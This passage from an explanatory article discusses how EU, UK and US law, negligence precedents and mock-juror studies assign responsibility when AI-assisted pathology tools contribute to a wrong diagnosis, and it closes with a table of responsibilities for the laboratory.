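The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments negotiated in 2026, postpones them to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, it sets the date at 2 December 2027. A laboratory should check the current text before planning around the 2028 date, because the European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices and diagnostics to a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply directly. The position of in-house models is even less clear, because they don't go through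 a notified body. The EU's rules on compensation for defective products are separate from both laws.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees diagnostic software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. A commercial tool needs a UKCA mark or, under transitional arrangements, an EU CE mark. An in-house exemption lets an institution make a device for its own use. Northern Ireland follows the EU's diagnostics regulation. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but NHS organisations in England must assess the clinical risks of health software before deploying it.

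Guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) can help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool, but it doesn't authorise one. NICE's *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2023) reports evidence from five studies, most of them retrospective and none from the UK.

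## Who is responsible for a suggested diagnosis

A laboratory can use an authorised tool exactly as its label requires and still report a wrong diagnosis. Who is responsible for the error depends partly on what "responsible" means.

Professional responsibility is a doctor's duty to practise competently. An employer or medical regulator can act on a breach even if no patient came to harm. Legal responsibility here mainly means liability, the duty to compensate an injured patient. Moral responsibility falls on whoever could have foreseen the error and should have prevented it. A hospital can be liable for a mistake its managers could not have prevented. A manufacturer can be morally at fault for a vague warning even if no patient can prove that the vagueness contributed to their injury.

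| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Signing pathologist | The search, the choice of region, extra stains and the final diagnosis |
| Laboratory director | The selection protocol, local validation, training, cut-offs and monitoring |
| Hospital | The purchase, staffing, time for each case and communication with patients |
| Manufacturer | The product, its label and warnings, its display and its updates |
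| Builder of the underlying model | The general image or language model inside the product, such as the language model in PathChat |

### Negligence and the standard of care

In both the United States and Germany, a patient suing for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). In the US, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, a judge decides and relies heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert. In England, a judge weighs the evidence of each side's experts.

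The negligence rulings below concern people who misread slides or scans without AI. They are the closest available guide to how a court might treat a pathologist who misread a slide while using a model.

In *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the English Court of Appeal considered four cervical smears that screeners had reported as negative. The three women they came from later developed invasive cancer. The court divided the case into three questions:

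1. What was on the slide?
2. Could a screener using reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a competent screener who saw it have treated the slide as negative?

The judge answers the first question as a matter of fact, even if the experts disagree. The other two depend on the standard of care. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, professionals are not negligent if a responsible body of their colleagues would have done the same. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the colleagues' view must have a logical basis.

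The court also accepted that a mistake is not automatically negligent. Under national standards, screeners were expected to detect 85% to 95% of abnormal smears, so even a good screener would miss some. The health authority still lost its appeal because, according to HSJ's *Legal briefing*, the judges found that a competent screener would have referred these slides to a supervisor.

In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a histopathologist diagnosed a biopsy from the sole of a patient's foot as a harmless ulcer, according to the barristers' chambers 12KBW. About eight months later, another biopsy revealed a malignant melanoma. The judge doubted that the *Bolam* test suits a missed diagnosis, because nobody is weighing the risks and benefits of two treatments and the opposing experts "cannot both be right". An earlier ruling bound him to apply it, which he did "with regret", as Quarterly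 Medical Law Review's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust [2020] EWHC 158 (QB)* (2020) recounts. He rejected the defence expert's opinion as indefensible, according to Exchange Chambers' *A review of recent clinical negligence cases*. A pathologist's defence therefore can't rely on finding one colleague who would have made the same mistake.

In *Morrissey v Health Service Executive* (2020), Ireland's Supreme Court considered a health service's liability for two outside laboratories that had misread a woman's smears for the national screening programme. Hayes Solicitors' *‘Dunne’ principles remain the appropriate legal test for medical negligence in Ireland* explains that the court kept the ordinary negligence test rather than creating a stricter one. But under the screening profession's own standard, RTÉ reported, screeners should have no doubt that a sample is adequate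 and free of suspicious material before they clear it. According to the Medical Independent (2020), the court also held that the health service was not vicariously liable for the laboratories but owed patients a duty that it could not delegate. On similar reasoning, a hospital that sends its slides to an outside laboratory that uses a region classifier might remain liable for the result.

A claim can fail even when the error is obvious if the patient cannot prove that the error caused harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a cancerous lump, and the delay cut the patient's estimated chance of cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the patient would probably not have been cured anyway. Many US states, however, allow compensation for a lost chance. A delay of several months in diagnosing a slow-growing prostate cancer may make no difference to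 treatment, in which case the patient may have no claim for the delay in either England or the US.

### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

A US patient can also sue the manufacturer under product liability law, which varies by state. The patient usually alleges one of these defects:

| Defect | Example in a region classifier |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The hospital received a corrupted copy of the model |
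| Design | The model gives confident answers on tissue it was never trained to recognise |
| Warning | The label omits a known weakness on crushed tissue |

To prove a design defect, a patient in many states must show that the manufacturer could have chosen a reasonable alternative design. Most states apply the learned intermediary rule to warnings, which requires the manufacturer of a prescription drug or medical device to warn the doctor, not the patient. A clear label can therefore move much of the legal risk from the manufacturer to the pathologist. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

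A manufacturer's liability under state law can also depend on how the FDA reviewed its device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks most state claims that would add to federal requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, which Galen Second Read also used. The law is less settled for De Novo devices such as Paige Prostate.

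### The EU's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products regardless of fault. It explicitly covers software and AI systems, as Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) notes. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive doesn't cover medical services, so national negligence law still governs a pathologist's own misreading.

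The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write for companies defending liability claims, report that the EU has corrected the date. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so a tool that a hospital bought in 2025 would normally stay under them unless a later update changed it so substantially that it counted as a new product.

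Patients can rarely show how a neural network went wrong, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume it. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

Several companies can be liable for the same tool. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI product under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it wasn't at fault. The builder of the underlying model can be liable as the maker of a defective component, but not if it released the model as free open-source software outside any commercial activity. In that case, the company that built the product on the model is liable. A hospital that develops a model for its own use may count as the manufacturer.

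A pathologist's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, although the manufacturer may later recover part of the compensation from the hospital. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the manufacturer is also liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software.

A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This "development risk" defence would be weak for a model that failed on a new scanner, because researchers have documented such failures for years.

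### Where the directive is in force

Every member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Lanphear and colleagues found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had shown no public progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law implementing the directive in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. EU directives don't generally bind private companies until a country has implemented them, so patients in countries that are late may have to rely on older law. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but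 the rest of the UK doesn't have to.

The national laws will differ. Finland excludes the development risk defence, so a manufacturer there could be liable for a weakness that no one could have found. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which may make it easier for patients to benefit from the presumptions. Lanphear and colleagues question whether the directive allows this.

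A separate AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including those against users of AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament debated in October 2026 whether to bring such rules back. For now, a patient who blames a hospital for using a sound tool carelessly must prove the carelessness under ordinary national law.

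### The lesion lay outside the chosen region

Suppose a pathologist draws a box around an inflamed gland, the model returns "benign" and the pathologist signs a benign report. A year later, the patient turns out to have a cancer that was visible on the same slide, 3 mm from the box.

If a diagnosis was missed because the model never received the relevant tissue, the pathologist who chose the regions had the best chance of preventing the error. The laboratory director may share the blame if the protocol let pathologists stop searching after a benign answer, and the hospital may share it if it left them no time to search. The manufacturer is hard to blame unless its display implied that the answer applied to the whole slide.

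The questions from *Penney* apply here almost unchanged. Experts can examine the slide to establish what it showed. The viewing log then helps show whether the pathologist failed to find the lesion or misinterpreted it. If the lesion never appeared on the screen at a useful magnification, the patient can argue that the pathologist didn't search properly. If it filled the screen for 40 seconds, the dispute is about whether a competent pathologist could have thought it benign, although the log can't prove that the pathologist was looking at the lesion.

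Missing a finding on any medical image can be negligent. In *EXP v Barker*, for example, an English trial judge found a neuroradiologist negligent for failing to identify and report an aneurysm on a brain scan.

Hindsight biases the review of a disputed slide, because a lesion seems obvious to anyone who knows it was cancer. The judge in *Penney* had to disregard the women's later cancers. A laboratory can reduce the bias by mixing the disputed slide with others and asking pathologists who don't know the outcome to read the whole set.

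### The pathologist accepted a wrong suggestion

In another case, the pathologist draws a box around the correct gland and records "suspicious for cancer". The model returns "benign", and the pathologist changes the report to "benign" without ordering a stain.

The pathologist could have ordered the stain, and the director could have required it before any diagnosis was changed from suspicious to benign. The manufacturer could have prevented the error if the model had a fault that better testing would have found.

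The recorded first diagnosis is probably the most important evidence. It weakens the pathologist's position by proving that they noticed the problem, but it also helps the patient show that the model's answer contributed to the harm. Without it, the manufacturer can argue that the pathologist would have called the gland benign anyway. The 7% overturning rate in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that such reversals are foreseeable, though it can't show what happened in a particular case.

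One wrong answer doesn't prove that the model was defective. If the label gives a miss rate of 1% of cancers, the missed cancer may be one of that 1%. A pattern of errors is much stronger evidence, so if the model had missed six of 40 cancers in crushed tissue (15%) and the label didn't mention crushed tissue, the patient would have a good argument that the product or its warning was defective. The manufacturer may hold the only records that show the pattern, because each hospital sees just a few such cases.

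If the laboratory's records show that staff pasted in screenshots, used an unapproved scanner or drew smaller regions than the label allowed, the manufacturer will argue that the hospital is to blame for the error. The exact image and model version used may settle this dispute, but nobody can reliably recover either from the signed report.

### The pathologist overruled a correct suggestion

If the model returns "cancer" and the pathologist wrongly reports the region as benign, the manufacturer fulfilled its responsibility. The pathologist could have ordered a stain or asked a colleague, and the director could have required one of these steps.

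Even if the model was right, the patient's case depends on whether a competent pathologist could have dismissed its warning without another check. The answer depends on how often such warnings are wrong, and a jury that hears only "the AI found the cancer" would not know that. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 regions contain cancer, and that the model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. It will correctly flag 95 regions and wrongly flag 90, so 49% of its "cancer" answers will be false alarms.

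Experiments with mock jurors suggest that it matters. In a 2025 study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. These are the results for a missed brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
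| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants were told how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The study had two cases and five versions of each. If each participant judged one case, each version had about 130 readers. The six-point gap between the first two rows could then easily be due to chance, but the rise to nearly 75% probably isn't.

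Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later study by the same team, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. This is a further reason to make the second read the default in pathology. AJMC (2026) points out that the study doesn't show whether two reads would help a doctor when the AI also misses the abnormality.

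Tacconelli and colleagues tested how people judge treatment decisions. Their participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation on her chemotherapy dose. They rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7:

| AI's recommendation and doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
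| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' third score, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

The two middle rows are the most informative because in both the patient received a nonstandard dose. US adults and German physicians rated giving that dose as significantly more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, while German adults made no clear distinction. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported matching results from 2,000 US adults given the same scenario. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely on medical experts, but the analysis included only 248 physicians, all recruited from four university hospitals.

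None of these experiments involved pathology. The finding most likely to apply to it is that jurors judge a doctor more harshly for overruling a correct AI warning than for missing the disease without AI. They may be harsher still when the AI is a region classifier, because the pathologist was interested enough in the tissue to draw a box around it. The experiments are less relevant to lesions outside the box, since the model gave no warning about them. They also used short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony and discuss it with each other.

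Fear of being blamed for disagreeing with the model can also affect care. In the example above, a pathologist who orders a stain every time they disagree with a "cancer" answer would order 90 unnecessary stains. To make an override defensible, the record should include the pathologist's first diagnosis, the reason for disagreeing, any further tests and the model's local error rate for that kind of tissue.

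### The model should have deferred

Suppose a prostate classifier trained only on benign tissue and the common type of prostate cancer receives a region of lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells. It returns "benign" with 97% confidence instead of deferring, and the pathologist agrees.

The manufacturer could have added a check for unfamiliar tissue, or at least a clear warning. It can hardly call the risk unforeseeable, since Dolezal and colleagues' lung model made the same kind of error. The laboratory director could have tested the tool on rare tumours before launch. The pathologist could have noticed that the cells didn't look like ordinary inflammation and asked for help.

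To prove a design defect in the US, the patient may have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have deferred this region. A stricter cut-off might have done so, but the manufacturer can reply that it would also have deferred too many other regions. If catching this lymphoma would have raised the deferral rate from 20% to 45%, the stricter cut-off may not have been reasonable. The patient would have a much stronger argument if a separate check for unfamiliar tissue could have caught it with only 2% more deferrals.

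*Penney* is again the closest precedent for the pathologist. The screeners in that case were at fault for clearing slides that they should have passed on. Asking for help can count in a doctor's favour. In *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), the judge found that it had been reasonable for doctors to get a second opinion from clinicians at another hospital, and so rejected a claim that they should have taken a biopsy.

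Deciding who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis requires records of the model's score, the cut-off for deferral that day and any earlier changes to that cut-off. If the laboratory director had recently loosened the cut-off to shorten the subspecialist's queue, the laboratory may be mainly at fault. If the software deferred the case but the pathologist signed the report without waiting for the expert, the model did not fail.

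### Should the signature carry all the responsibility?

The traditional view is that the pathologist who signs the report is responsible for it. Only the pathologist sees the whole case, and only the pathologist can reject the AI's suggestion or order another test. Holding one doctor accountable also gives patients someone to ask. The US Federation of State Medical Boards took this position for medicine generally in 2024, advising that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI. Manufacturers tend to agree. *AI in Medical Imaging*, by the software company Pathomation, reviewed the intended-use statements of AI tools that help select patients for targeted drugs and found that the statements consistently describe the tools as a "diagnostic aid".

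Critics reply that a signature doesn't give the pathologist much control. The pathologist usually didn't choose the tool, can't inspect its training data and won't hear about its errors at other hospitals. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation, in which the nearest person takes the blame when a complex system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

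The criticism of holding the pathologist fully responsible is strongest when they had no realistic way to detect the fault, for example when an unannounced update had reversed some of the model's answers. It is weaker when the pathologist accepted "benign" for a gland they had just called suspicious, because they could have checked with another stain. Full responsibility also gives manufacturers and hospitals less reason to prevent errors, because they would never pay for them.

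Some would therefore hold institutions and manufacturers more responsible, because they can spread the cost through insurance and prices and can fix a fault for every patient at once. The American Medical Association's policy on AI is that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for their systems' failures. In the European Parliament debate, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay.

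Opponents reply that more liability would discourage companies from selling useful tools and raise prices for the small hospitals that might benefit most. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. But the Act doesn't compensate injured patients, so it can't replace liability law. A more convincing objection is that a manufacturer shouldn't pay when a hospital ignored the label or a pathologist chose the wrong tissue.

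The fairest arrangement is for each party to answer for what it controls. The pathologist would be responsible for the search and the final judgement, the laboratory for its rules and settings, the hospital for time and staffing, and the manufacturer for the model and its warnings. This works only if the records show which of these failed. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends tracking who overruled whom and which was right. Casu works for a company that sells pathology software, but these records would help expose a faulty product as well as a careless pathologist.

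### Reporting without a pathologist

A more radical proposal is to remove the pathologist from some cases. In *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2025), El-Khoury and Zaatari describe an arrangement in which laboratory staff would prepare and scan the slides, and the referring doctor would question a model such as PathChat, order more stains if needed and make the final diagnosis. They list faster reports, lower costs and less disagreement between readers as possible advantages, but think the arrangement is unlikely in the near future.

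Cervical screening provides a partial precedent, as AutoPap released some slides that nobody had examined. A laboratory might do the same with the most clearly benign biopsies if a whole-slide tool were authorised for this and audits had shown a very low miss rate.

El-Khoury and Zaatari themselves raise the main objections. Models can misclassify rare or ambiguous cases and may do worse for patient groups missing from their training data. Pathologists who see fewer routine cases could lose skills they need for difficult ones. El-Khoury and Zaatari also ask whether a referring doctor without training in pathology could challenge a wrong answer.

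In *Penney*, the Court of Appeal quoted the rule that doctors who claim to have a special skill must show the ordinary skill of that specialty. A urologist who diagnoses tissue with a chatbot might therefore have to meet the standard expected of a pathologist.

A region classifier could work this way only if the regions were selected automatically. That would make it a different product, which would need new evidence, including evidence from benign cases. An organisation would also have to agree in advance to take responsibility for missed cancers, since no pathologist would have signed the report.

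### Telling the patient and reporting the error

Laboratories often discover old errors when they review earlier slides after a new diagnosis. In the Morrissey case, a 2014 review found that the laboratories had misreported the smears from 2009 and 2012, but nobody told Ruth Morrissey until 2018. The trial judge awarded €2,152,508 against the health service and both laboratories, and another €10,000 in nominal damages against the health service for not telling her, according to Irish Legal News' *HSE and labs’ appeal dismissed in Ruth Morrissey cervical smear case*. Although the second award was small, learning of an error four years late can damage a patient's trust in every later report.

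Many health systems now require openness about serious errors. In England, hospitals have had a legal duty of candour since 2014. If the model contributed to an error, the hospital should tell the patient so, without using the model as an excuse. A hospital can also explain its use of AI in its general patient information, so that patients don't first hear of it after a mistake.

The laboratory should also report the error outside the hospital. US hospitals must report within ten working days any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. In the EU, the manufacturer must report serious incidents to the authorities, so the laboratory needs to inform the manufacturer quickly. Staff should save the slide, the image and the log before anyone reruns the case on a newer version of the model.

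Records may need to be kept for many years because, under the new EU directive, a patient's right to claim against a manufacturer normally expires after ten years but can last 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

### A responsibility table for the laboratory

The laboratory should replace each role in the table below with a named person and a deputy before the tool goes live. The table can't change anyone's legal liability to a patient, but it can prevent checks from being missed because everyone assumed someone else was doing them.

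| Matter | Who is responsible | What they must do | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Signing pathologist | Search all the tissue and follow the selection protocol | The scan, every box, its magnification and the time |
| Accepting a suggestion | Signing pathologist | Record a diagnosis first; order a stain or ask a colleague before changing "suspicious" to "benign" | First and final diagnoses, with the reason for any change |
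| Override | Signing pathologist | Get a stain or second opinion before reporting a "cancer" answer as benign, unless the director has exempted that kind of case | The reason, the further test and its result |
| Deferral settings | Laboratory director | Approve every change to a cut-off in writing, and never loosen one only to shorten a queue | Old and new cut-offs, the date and the evidence for the change |
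| Deferred cases | Signing pathologist and named subspecialist | Wait for the expert's opinion before signing any case that the protocol refers | Times of referral, opinion and sign-out |
| Records | Laboratory director, with the hospital's records manager | Keep the model's exact input and output for as long as a patient could bring a claim | Input image, model version, score, answer and cut-off |
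| Contract and updates | Hospital | Require the manufacturer to announce changes, share known failures and provide evidence after an incident | The contract, update notices and safety warnings |
| Disclosure to patients | Treating doctor, with the pathologist; the hospital checks that it happens | Explain the error, its effect on treatment and any part the model played | Date of the conversation and what the patient was told |
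| Incident reports | Laboratory director | Preserve the evidence, tell the manufacturer and meet the regulator's deadline | The report, the replies and the corrective action |
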